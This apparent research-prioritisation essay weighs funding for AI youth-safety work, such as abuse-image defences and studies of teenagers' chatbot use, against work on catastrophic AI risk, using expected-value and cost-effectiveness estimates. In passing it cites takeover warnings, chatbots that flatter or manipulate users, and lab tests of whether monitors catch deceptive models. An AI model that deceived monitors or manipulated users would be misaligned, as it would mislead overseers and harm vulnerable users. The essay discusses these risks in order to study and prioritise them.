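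A harder problem is how to release an open-weight model that people can adapt for ordinary purposes but not for making abuse images. Kale and colleagues consider this one of the most urgent problems, because most AI-generated abuse material comes from openly available models. Existing defences often require the developer to train against the harmful task, which the law forbids in the case of abuse images. Researchers need a method that works without the material, and they can use substitutes for the material to look for one.

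The IAPS survey includes an area called "limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks", which covers some of the same earlier research. Five experts rated its tractability at 2.8, with some of the strongest disagreement in the survey. They were thinking mainly of language models, so the rating is only a loose guide. Even successful research would come too late for models that people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall them.

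Another open problem is how to find out automatically whether a model can make abuse images, without making any. Hosting sites could use such a tool because people upload far too many models to check by hand. It could examine the model's internal workings, or stop the process before an image forms. According to Kale and colleagues, nobody has yet tried the first approach for this purpose. Researchers also have trouble checking whether any method works, since they can't lawfully compare its results with what the model produces.

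The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* could remove part of that obstacle in the UK. Since June 29, 2026, ministers have had the power to create a legal defence for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce illegal images. Testers aren't protected until ministers make regulations and authorise them, and ministers can attach conditions and charge fees. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A university team would probably do best to work with one of them.

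The government's factsheet, also called *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the defence could cover possession of models that offenders have specially adapted. Once that part of the Act comes into force, possessing such a model will be a crime with a maximum sentence of five years, so a researcher who collected them without authorisation could be breaking the law even if they never produced an image.

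Changes in the law could remove some of the need for new technical methods, though some people argue they could remove all of it by letting researchers use the usual ones. With legal permission, a team could test a model by prompting it. But legal permission wouldn't protect the team from what it saw, help it check thousands of uploads a day, or make an open model harder to misuse. A funder should still treat legal access as a possible project in its own right, since one workable permission scheme could help every later team.

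Some useful studies need no permission. Kale and colleagues checked 14 popular image and video generators for public safety documents. Five had none, and among the other nine, only the documents for two versions of OpenAI's Sora discussed child abuse material. A company may have safeguards it doesn't describe, so the study measures openness rather than safety. But anyone could repeat it each year, and a regulator could use the results to decide which companies to question.

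### Studying real conversations with teenagers

Researchers can lawfully study most conversations between teenagers and chatbots. What they usually lack is permission from the families and records from the companies.

In the United States, federal research rules normally require a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement. This protects children but can also distort a study, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot out of fear of their father is unlikely to ask him for permission to take part. Ethics boards can waive parental permission in some cases, including some research on abused or neglected children, if the researchers protect the participants in another way. A team should ask its ethics board about a waiver before it designs the study.

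The researchers also need to decide what to do if they read that a child is in danger. They may have a legal duty to report abuse, so they can't promise complete confidentiality. Removing names from the records protects privacy, but then nobody can find a child who needs help. One compromise is to have a clinician check new conversations quickly, while the team can still contact the participants, and to remove the names afterwards. This costs money and limits how many conversations a small team can handle.

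Researchers can get the records in several ways. Teenagers can download and donate their own chat histories, which gives the researchers independence but produces small, selective samples. A school can share records from a classroom chatbot, though pupils may be more guarded there than at home. Researchers can also ask a company for its records, but it can refuse or allow only questions it likes. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but this helps with a particular chatbot only if the law classes it as one of those services.

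Even a company may not know which of its users are teenagers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a chatbot's 100,000 users are under 18, and that an age-estimation system flags 90% of them but also 10% of the adults. It will flag 9,000 teenagers and 9,000 adults, so half of the users it flags as teenagers will be adults. It will also miss 1,000 teenagers, and those who write like adults may differ from the rest. Researchers could measure these errors with volunteers whose ages they have checked, but they would have to collect sensitive information.

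Showing cause is harder still, because the effects may be small. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people that a simple experiment needs in each of two groups:

people in each group = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance.

- For an effect of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small, each group needs 400 people.
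- For an effect of 0.03, about the size of the link that Zhang and colleagues found between intensive chatbot use and lower well-being, each group needs about 17,800.

The second experiment would need roughly 36,000 people to complete it. If 60% dropped out, as happened in the study by Zhang and colleagues, it would have to start with about 89,000. Errors in age estimation would increase the number further. If half of the participants were really adults whom the safeguard didn't affect, the measured effect would halve and the experiment would need four times as many people.

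A university could rarely recruit that many teenagers, but a large chatbot company could include them in a staggered launch. The company would still have to ask them about loneliness, because usage records don't show it. Outside researchers without a company partner should look for larger effects, perhaps by studying a high-risk group or testing a big change in how a chatbot behaves.

Even a company cannot answer some questions directly. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, and that a chatbot raised the rate by a tenth. Detecting this would take two groups of about 16 million teenagers each, which together exceed the teenage population of the United States. Running the experiment would also be indefensible. Researchers have to study an earlier outcome, such as whether a reply leads a teenager to contact a helpline or a trusted adult. They then need separate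 evidence that such contact saves lives.

### Which questions are ready

The table applies the four questions to some possible projects. The judgments are rough, and a researcher with unusual access could reach different ones.

| Question | Main obstacle | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| When do child psychologists disagree with benchmark scores? | Finding and paying enough graders | Yes |
| Do chatbots become less safe after 20 exchanges with a simulated teenager? | Simulated teenagers may not behave like real ones | Yes |
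| How complete must data cleaning be before an image model can't combine two concepts? | Results with harmless pictures may not carry over | Yes, with substitutes |
| Can an open model resist harmful retraining? | No proven method, and developers would have to adopt it | Yes, with substitutes, but with long odds |
| Can a given image model produce abuse material? | The law forbids the direct test | Only for authorised testers |
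| How well does a detector find new abuse material? | Researchers can't hold the test images | Only with a hotline or the police |
| Does a new safeguard make teenagers less lonely? | The company controls the product and the users | Only with a company |
| Does two years of chatbot companionship make teenagers lonelier? | Consent, dropout and a small effect | A pilot is ready; the full study needs data access or a large budget |

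A student should normally choose a question they can study without anyone else's permission, or join a group that already has permission. An established researcher can reasonably spend a year negotiating an agreement with a hotline if they have a smaller study to fall back on.

A funder can pay to remove the obstacles in the table. A secure laboratory at a hotline or a shared panel of consenting families could serve many teams, none of which could justify the cost alone. Before paying for the research, the funder should get a written access agreement that allows the teams to publish results the data holder dislikes.

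## Weighing youth safety against catastrophic risks

A funder who could build a secure laboratory at a hotline could spend the same money on research to stop AI systems from killing people on a huge scale. A fair comparison is between what the next project on each side would achieve, measured in the same unit. One mistake is to weigh the death of everyone on Earth against the benefit of one chatbot study, although no single project would prevent the whole catastrophe. Another is to weigh the children already harmed against a disaster that may never happen, and count the disaster as zero.

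### The expected-value argument

The usual argument for working on catastrophic risk is that even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction is worth a lot when everyone's life is at stake:

expected lives saved = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the project removes × people counted

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and a project reduces that chance by one part in 100,000, from 10% to 9.9999%. With 8 billion people alive, the project would save 8,000 lives in expectation, or about 320,000 years of life if each person has 40 years left. By comparison, the earlier estimate for American teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support was roughly 170 to 16,500 years of healthy life lost per year, and no single project would prevent all of that loss.

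The answer is an expected value. The project will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody. The answer also depends heavily on the inputs, which are all invented.

| Assumptions | Chance of extinction | Share removed | People counted | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Extinction less likely | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 80 |
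| Project less effective | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 80 |
| Both | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | Less than 1 |
| Future people count fully | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 trillion | About 1 million |
| Future people count 1% as much | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | Equivalent to 18 billion | 18,000 |

The trillion future people are roughly those who would be born over the next 8,000 years at today's birth rate. Someone who gives them full weight will usually favour work on extinction, even if the other figures are pessimistic. But the argument doesn't depend on counting future people. In the starting case, the benefit to people alive today is 8,000 lives, which is large for one project.

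The share of the risk that a project removes is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody can observe the same world with and without the project. That share can be negative, since a safety technique might make AI systems more useful and so speed up the development of dangerous ones. If a project has a 55% chance of reducing the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help.

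### What leading researchers said in late 2026

Several prominent researchers now think the chance of disaster is too high to call tiny. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

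Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports his estimate and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

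Only Hubinger's figure fits directly into the formula. Christiano's warning is about a takeover, which might leave most people alive but powerless, so using it would require another guess about how many would die and how bad life would be for the rest. The people making these judgments have spent years thinking about the danger, and some chose the field because they already feared it. But they also know the systems well, and all of them have worked at leading AI companies.

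Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite one that put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. For a disaster that kills at least 800 million people by 2030, they give a range of 0.01% to 0.35%. A project that removed one part in 100,000 of that risk would save about 1 to 28 lives in expectation, counting only the minimum of 800 million deaths. The forecasters made these estimates before much of the recent progress in AI, which is a reason to treat them as too low, though we can't tell by how much.

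### The MIT survey of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, also ran the broadest recent comparison of AI risks. They asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

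Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new precautions, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

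| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These are the five risks with the highest average severity, but the differences between them are too small to mean much. Average severity can also hide the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most. The experts thought weapons were more likely than competition to cause one, though both have the same average.

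Near the other end, overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity. The welfare of AI systems also received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that it is unimportant, because their scale covered only harm to people and institutions. Six of the 24 risks had less than a 10% chance of catastrophe even without new precautions, and none fell below 5% with them.

None of the 24 categories is about children. Harms to children are spread across several categories, each of which also covers many harms to adults.

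| Harm to young people | Category in the survey | What else the category covers | Experts who said they knew the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated abuse material | Toxic content | Hate speech, extremism, profanity | 58 |
| Fake nude images and blackmail | Fraud and scams | Plagiarism, impersonation for money | 93 |
| Emotional dependence | Overreliance and unsafe use | Misplaced trust in a medical emergency | 111 |
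| Loss of thinking skills | Loss of human agency | Handing major decisions to AI | 127 |

Some experts did consider children. One gave severe harm from loss of human agency a 10% chance, partly because growing reliance on AI for emotional support might cause a spike in suicides among young people. Another, commenting on toxic content, mentioned deaths and long-term effects on children. But the ratings don't show how much these concerns contributed to each score.

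The severity scale was also a poor fit for most harm to children. MIT FutureTech explains that it covers ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy. None is psychological or developmental. Between 1 and 99 deaths counts as "substantial", the middle level, and injuries without deaths count as "minor". If chatbots caused ten teenage deaths a year, the five-year total would be "substantial", but a generation of lonelier teenagers would have no obvious place on the scale. When all 272 experts could name up to three risks that worried them most, overreliance ranked 8th instead of 20th, perhaps partly because this question didn't use the scale.

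The survey's percentages don't belong in the extinction formula because they include disasters much smaller than extinction. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people saves 1 life in expectation, compared with 8,000 for one that would kill all 8 billion. A purely financial disaster might kill nobody. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that went well overall. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against adding the percentages together, because the risks overlap.

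The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to answer surveys about AI risk may worry more than other experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The survey is still useful for thinking about how far work can reduce a risk. The experts expected practical precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. If that took 100,000 person-years of work, the average person-year would reduce the chance by one in a million. If it took 10 million, the average person-year would achieve a hundredth of that. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and one more researcher may achieve much less than the average. The survey ranked dangers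 by how bad the experts considered them and didn't ask how tractable each one was, so the ranking doesn't show where another researcher would do the most good.

### The case for youth safety

Offenders have already used AI to make sexual images of identifiable children, and families have gone to court over teenagers' deaths. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026), the first harms to society from language models were teenage suicides, not the exotic attacks that safety researchers had focused on. A researcher who helps a hotline find victims faster doesn't have to assume that a new kind of disaster is possible.

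Documented harm justifies more confidence that a problem exists, but not that it is larger than an undocumented one. A disaster that ends humanity can't have happened before, so there are no earlier cases to document. The evidence is also uneven within youth safety. The same Foundation for American Innovation post criticises sweeping claims that AI is harmful for children or is causing a major decline in their mental health. The argument from documented harm is therefore much stronger for abuse images than for loneliness or learning.

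Another argument is that adults owe children more than they owe strangers. A child can't judge a product's risks as well as an adult can, and often has no say in whether to use it, for instance when a school introduces a chatbot. Most people think that anyone who exposes a child to danger, or has charge of a child, must protect that child even when the same effort could do more good elsewhere. For example, a teacher must not leave a class unsupervised to earn money for a charity that saves lives.

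This duty applies most strongly to AI companies, schools, parents and the governments that regulate them. It is weaker for an independent researcher who has no connection with the children and didn't create the risk. It also doesn't clearly favour youth safety over catastrophic risk, because extinction would kill more than 2 billion children. In the starting case, the project would save over 2,000 children in expectation. Someone who still prefers youth safety must give extra weight to children harmed by particular people or products, or to harm that is already happening.

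Faster feedback is a more practical advantage. A team that changes how a chatbot answers suicidal teenagers can check within weeks whether child psychologists prefer the new replies. Suppose a funder backs ten projects at $1 million each per year, and only one works. Without feedback, the successful project receives $2 million over two years. If the funder can identify it after the first year and move all the money there, it receives $11 million, more than five times as much.

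That advantage could decide a close comparison, but it wouldn't make up for a thousandfold difference. It also doesn't apply to all youth safety research, since a study of AI's effect on learning may take a decade. Some work on catastrophic risk gives quick feedback too. For example, researchers can build a deceptive model and see within days whether a monitor detects the deception, but they can't quickly check whether success in the laboratory will prevent a disaster.

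Many people also distrust any calculation in which a tiny probability multiplied by a huge number outweighs everything else. A stranger could demand your wallet and promise to use it to save a quadrillion lives. However little you believed the promise, a large enough number of lives would outweigh your doubt and the calculation would favor handing over the wallet, which means the method is flawed somewhere.

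The strength of this objection depends on why the probability is tiny. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, the danger is not far-fetched. The one-in-a-million figure comes from dividing a large shared task into small contributions, such as one person's vote or one firefighter's part in preventing fires across a country. Refusing to act on such small chances would rule out many sensible things that people do together. The objection is much stronger if the 10% is a guess and the true chance could be 0.01%, or if the result depends on a trillion people who may never exist.

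If catastrophic risk work appears to have a large advantage, that estimate should also be reduced before anyone acts on it, though some advantage may remain. Someone who makes rough estimates for many projects and picks the highest will tend to pick one that was overestimated, and the rougher the estimates, the larger the overestimate tends to be. Estimates of a project's effect on extinction could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Estimates for youth safety are uncertain too, but the number of young people and the length of their lives limit how wrong they can be.

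### Dividing effort among moral outlooks

People may still be unsure after considering these arguments whether future generations count fully, or whether duties to children should override a larger expected benefit elsewhere. They could choose the option that is best on average across the moral outlooks they find plausible. An outlook that counts a trillion future people will then usually decide the result, even if they think it is probably wrong, because its numbers are so much bigger.

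The alternative is to give each outlook a share of resources roughly in proportion to how plausible it seems. Karnofsky defended a version of this in 2016 under the name "worldview diversification". A funder with $10 million might find an outlook focused on extinction 80% plausible and one focused on present duties to children 20% plausible. That funder would then put $8 million into catastrophic risk and $2 million into youth safety.

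Under the first outlook, if a dollar for youth safety does almost no good, the funder has given up about 20% of the good it could have done. Under the second, the same $2 million may be the only part of the budget that does what matters most. Dividing the money avoids the worst result under either outlook but also rules out the best.

For a large funder, the loss can be smaller because the last dollars in a field usually achieve the least. Suppose the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, and a funder's $90 million would raise spending on a field from $10 million to $100 million. Moving a fifth of that money elsewhere would leave the field with $82 million and lose only about 9% of the benefit of the funder's $90 million.

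This method depends on how plausible each moral outlook is, which nobody can measure. The shares can also depend on how people group the outlooks. Two closely related views may receive more if they are counted separately than if they are combined. The method also suits funders better than individuals, who can usually specialise and leave the division of effort to the wider community. A researcher who spends two days a week on chatbots for teenagers and three on biological weapons may become an expert in neither.

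People weighing the two should then look at how the community already divides its effort. The main philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety and other catastrophic risks in 2026, while the estimates for youth safety ranged from $15 million to about $175 million. Someone who wants youth safety to get a larger share can help by working on it full-time, even if they think catastrophic risk should receive most of the money.

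People on each side can also gain by choosing projects that the other side values. A supporter of work on extinction risk would object less to the $2 million if it paid for tests or laws that reduced both kinds of risk. People disagree about how common such projects are.

### Whether child-safety laws help with larger risks

Child safety has attracted more political support than catastrophic risk. Transformer cites polls in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector, and 78% of people in the UK wanted safety checks before children could use AI products. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told the publication that concern for children had made safety part of a debate otherwise dominated by the race with China.

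The hope is that laws passed for children will give regulators powers they can use more widely. Weiss compares AI with car seats, which manufacturers must test before selling. A company that must look for ways its product could hurt a child might also have to look for ways it could help someone build a weapon. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, favours rules on how companies design their products, because such rules can also catch harms nobody has foreseen. She adds that chatbots can flatter and manipulate adults just as easily, so limits on this would protect everyone.

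The MIT survey partly supports this idea. Saeri and colleagues found that experts held developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other bodies that set rules, mainly responsible for nearly all 24 risks. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable. A rule that makes developers pay for the harm they cause, or disclose their safety practices, could therefore help with many risks at once. But this is inferred from who is responsible, and doesn't show that any child-safety law has had such an effect.

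Whether a measure helps beyond childhood depends on what it requires.

| Measure | Would it protect adults? | Would it reduce catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | No | No |
| Ban on companion chatbots for minors | No | No |
| Limits on manipulation for all users | Yes | Possibly, if dangerous systems would rely on persuasion |
| Independent testing before release | Yes, if the tests cover adult users | Only if testers also look for dangerous capabilities |
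| Disclosure of safety practices and incidents | Yes | Yes, if it covers models that companies use only internally |

California's AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act, shows how the broader parts of a child safety bill can get lost. The original bill would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit, the part that would have most helped supporters of wider AI safety. Common Sense Media preferred that version, but only a weaker one without the audit reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could end up banning minors from using these products. This is only one bill in one state, but it counts against assuming that popular support for protecting children will get general safety rules passed.

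Even a successful audit law would have limits. A car-seat test for chatbots examines a finished product and its conversations with teenagers. Testing for catastrophic risk may have to happen before a company uses a model internally, with the safeguards removed and specialists in biology or computer security present. The two kinds of testing could share legal powers, rules on independence and secure access to models, but they would need different tests and mostly different staff.

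National laws also do more to protect children than to prevent global catastrophes. A country that requires safer chatbots protects the children who use them there. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a country could regulate AI with dangerous capabilities and still be at risk because other countries had not.

### The worry about narrow laws

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, welcomes attention to child safety but told Transformer he fears a patchwork of laws that treat different risks differently. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that also cover risks to children. The Foundation for American Innovation counted dozens of state bills on AI and child safety in 2025 and expected well over a hundred in 2026. A company that must satisfy many such laws may spend its safety staff's time on compliance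 and still leave gaps where no law applies.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the sharper objection that children can get around age gates by lying about their age, opening a new account or persuading a parent to give them an adult one. When Louisiana restricted access to pornography, Leicht says, traffic moved from mainstream sites that complied to less responsible ones. Downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, surged after the UK brought in its Online Safety Act. Age gates also leave the adult version of the chatbot unchanged, and when something goes wrong, the company can blame the child who got around the gate or the child's parents.

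These examples show that many people avoid age checks. They don't show that the checks protect nobody, which Leicht comes close to claiming. Suppose 40% of children get round an age check and the other 60% stop using an unsafe chatbot. If those who get round it face the same danger as before, harm falls by 60%. If they move to a product twice as dangerous, harm falls by only 20%. To judge an age check, researchers would need to know where children go next as well as how many get round it.

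Leicht worries more that a narrow law would use up a rare political opportunity. Once legislators have passed a law on AI and children, they may feel they have dealt with AI. Companies have a reason to encourage this, since a separate mode for teenagers costs them less than rules for every user. Leicht would rather have lawmakers set general safety goals and license private organisations to enforce them, partly because rules written for today's chatbots may soon be out of date.

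The Foundation for American Innovation raises a different political danger, saying that some people who oppose AI in general treat child safety as a useful way into the debate. If legislators come to see child-safety bills as a cover for something else, both causes could lose support. Advocates who want a child-safety law to include powers over catastrophic risk should therefore say so openly and defend those powers separately.

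Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. The polls show that people want action, and the bills show that legislators respond, but neither shows whether attention to children adds to attention to larger risks or replaces it. A researcher could find out more by following a few hundred AI bills, recording which began with general testing or disclosure rules, and checking how many kept them. It would be harder to determine what legislators would have done about catastrophic risk if the child-safety bills had never existed.

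### Whether the research transfers

Technical results can spread without legislation, so evidence about laws is a poor guide to spillovers in research. The best candidate for such a spillover is the work by Kale and colleagues on keeping image models from combining two harmless concepts into a prohibited one. Developers face a similar problem when they remove dangerous biology from a language model's training data, because the model might piece together what they removed. Defences that stop people from retraining an open-weight model could likewise keep them from using it to make abuse images or to get help with weapons.

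This evidence suggests that the problems are similar, but it doesn't yet show that solutions to one will work for the other. Some evidence suggests they won't. A defence that depends on training with harmful examples may work for weapons but be useless to a child-safety team, which can't lawfully use abuse material. Transfer from child safety to other fields looks more promising, because a defence that needs no harmful examples could suit any field where the examples are illegal or too dangerous to share.

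The case is weaker for chatbot conversations. Good results don't always transfer even from one child-safety test to another, as GPT-5.4's very different ranks on KORA and CAREBench showed. Research on flattery might help, because a model that tells teenagers what they want to hear may do the same with safety researchers. Research on age estimation, homework or how to respond when a child reveals abuse probably has little to offer people working to prevent extinction.

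Researchers could test some of these links cheaply. They could apply a defence developed with harmless pictures to a language model and a set of restricted topics, then measure how much of the protection remains. Until someone runs such tests, a spillover should count for little in an estimate.

If the starting case is right, a youth safety project with 1% of the effect of direct work on extinction would save 80 lives in expectation, which is probably more good than it would do for teenagers directly. Anyone who wants their youth project to look good on every moral outlook therefore has a strong motive to claim a small effect on extinction risk, and the claim is almost impossible to disprove. This gives funders a reason to be strict about such claims. A project designed for another purpose is also unlikely to be the best way to prevent extinction. A funder can ask the applicant to name a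 team working on catastrophic risk that would use the result, and then ask that team whether it would pay for the work from its own budget.

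## Working out an estimate and choosing a project

Suppose a funder has $1 million for research on how chatbots should reply to teenagers who seek emotional support. Cotton-Barratt's formula, pB ÷ (R × ln(y ÷ z)), gives a first estimate of what the money would achieve. A "solution" here is a set of changes to chatbot replies that the main companies adopt and that prevents much of the harm to these teenagers.

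### A worked estimate

The earlier harm range covers only American teenagers, but the spending range covers work in several countries. Using both unchanged would be a boundary error, so the inputs below include a multiplier for teenagers in other countries whom the same changes would protect.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to American teenagers (years of healthy life lost per year) | 170 | 1,700 | 16,500 | The earlier range, which rests partly on guesses |
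| Multiplier for other countries | 2 | 5 | 15 | Guess |
| Share of the harm that a solution prevents | 20% | 50% | 80% | Guess |
| R, yearly spending on this question | $3 million | $10 million | $35 million | Guess that it gets a fifth of the $15–175 million spent on youth safety |
| p, chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches y | 5% | 20% | 50% | Guess |
| y ÷ z, that total compared with spending so far | 5 | 20 | 500 | Guess |

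With the middle figures, B is 1,700 × 5 × 0.5, or 4,250 years of healthy life per year. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the estimate is

(0.2 × 4,250) ÷ ($10 million × 3.0) = about 28 years of healthy life per extra $1 million.

This is roughly $35,000 per year of healthy life. A researcher who costs $175,000 a year would save about five years of healthy life for each year of work.

The guesses about p and y ÷ z imply that doubling total spending gives a 4.6% chance of a solution, within Kwa's range of 1% to 100%. The estimate leaves out deaths. If chatbots caused ten extra suicides a year among American teenagers, and changes to the chatbots' replies prevented those deaths at the same rate as the other harm, the result would rise by about a third, to 38 years per $1 million.

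Whether $35,000 is a good price depends on what else the money could fund. Health economists in the United States often consider a treatment good value if it costs less than $100,000 to $150,000 per year of healthy life. But the formula that gave $35,000 also gave a rough estimate of $110 for research on ageing. Neither estimate is reliable enough to justify choosing ageing research on this basis alone, though the comparison shows that research on a neglected question about a real harm can still be a poor buy for someone free to fund anything.

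### Which guess matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Years per $1 million at its low value | At its high value | Larger result ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to American teenagers | 3 | 275 | 97 |
| Yearly spending | 95 | 8 | 12 |
| Chance of a solution | 7 | 71 | 10 |
| Multiplier for other countries | 11 | 85 | 7.5 |
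| Share of harm prevented | 11 | 45 | 4 |
| y ÷ z | 53 | 14 | 4 |

The harm estimate affects the answer far more than anything else. If the six errors are independent, combining them with the logarithmic method used earlier for harm gives a range of about 560-fold, from less than 1 to roughly 420 years of healthy life per $1 million. Nearly two-fifths of that uncertainty comes from one number in the harm estimate, the share of exposed teenagers whom the AI leaves worse off.

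The middle harm figure implies that this share is about 0.7%. If a good study found it was 0.1%, the estimate would drop to 4 years of healthy life per $1 million, and if it found 5%, the estimate would rise to 200. A funder whose next-best option costs $50,000 per year of healthy life should choose this research only if the share is above about 0.5%.

Nobody knows whether the true share is above or below 0.5%. Anne Maheux, the psychologist who followed middle schoolers, told NPR's Rhitu Chatterjee that troubled children may seek out AI and the AI may then make their troubles worse. That makes a share of zero less likely but doesn't establish how large the share is. The first grant on this question should therefore probably go to measuring the harm, even if the funder mainly wants safer replies.

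More precision about y ÷ z would hardly help, so a week of debate about how long the research will take would mostly be wasted.

### A break-even test against a larger area

Comparing two areas does not require an estimate of the harm in either. Suppose, for illustration, that people spend $50 million a year on a smaller area and $500 million on a larger one, and that the two are equally tractable. An extra dollar raises spending on the smaller area by a percentage ten times as large, so the larger area is the better choice only if solving it would do more than ten times as much good.

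Suppose the funder then learns that companies spend another $200 million a year on the smaller area without publishing the work. Total spending there is therefore $250 million, and the threshold falls from ten to two.

The same correction has to apply to both sides. If companies also spend an unpublished $1 billion on the larger area, its total becomes $1.5 billion and the threshold goes back up to six. Differences in tractability matter too. The full rule is

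threshold = (spending on larger area ÷ spending on smaller area) × (tractability of smaller area ÷ tractability of larger area).

If doubling the effort would solve twice as large a share of the larger problem, the threshold halves.

Using the real figures for late 2026 and excluding company teams, the main philanthropic funders expect to give $1.85 billion to AI safety and other catastrophic risks, compared with $15–76 million for youth safety. At equal tractability, work on catastrophic risk is the better choice if solving that problem would do more than 24 to 123 times as much good as solving youth safety, depending on which youth safety figure is used. The choice then depends on this ratio, which some people's moral views put far above that range and others' do not.

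### Personal fit

An estimate for a whole area describes an average project by an average researcher. Suppose a year of average work is worth 3 units in one area and 1 unit in another. Someone who would be average in the first area but five times as productive as average in the second should choose the second, where their year of work would be worth 5 units instead of 3.

Grant applications are an easy way to find out how well you fit a project. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for studies of people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million for each project. Applicants had to explain how they would get consent, who would review the ethics, what they would do if a teenager revealed an immediate danger, and what clinical or safeguarding expertise the team had. They also had to show evidence that they could recruit participants. A computer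 scientist who can't meet these requirements needs to find a collaborator before applying.

Clinicians, by contrast, may know what a good reply to a distressed teenager looks like but often have no way to test thousands of replies. Anthropic's $5 million programme for evaluating how AI affects the wellbeing of users of any age includes technical support and access to its models. Anthropic wants clinical experts to help design the evaluations, so a psychologist with a clear idea could be a stronger candidate than an engineer with better testing tools.

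Access to young people is a large part of fit, especially for research on heavy users. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that only 4% of American teenagers in the Pew survey said they used chatbots "almost constantly". A team that wanted 800 of these teenagers, enough for a simple experiment looking for a small effect, would have to screen about 20,000. A researcher who already works with a large school district might manage this, but most others would not.

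Fit also depends on what a person would give up. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, funds work in fields including game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. Its grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A cryptographer with a good chance of winning one would give up a lot by spending two years learning to interview 14-year-olds.

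### Whether someone else would do the work

A project's value is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened anyway. Suppose a result is worth 100 units if nobody else produces it, but there is a 60% chance that another team will publish the same thing a year later, in which case having it a year early is worth 20 units. The project's expected value is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 units.

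Companies will do some of the work themselves, particularly when it makes a product easier to defend. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI had 170 clinicians rate replies and help write better ones. On OpenAI's own tests, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 77% to 91%. An outside team that spent that year writing better replies for ChatGPT would have added little.

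Outsiders have more to offer where a company has published a number but left the important question unanswered. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covers OpenAI's first report on teenage use. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of those chats would have ended by then anyway. The missing figure is how often similar chats ended that soon without a reminder.

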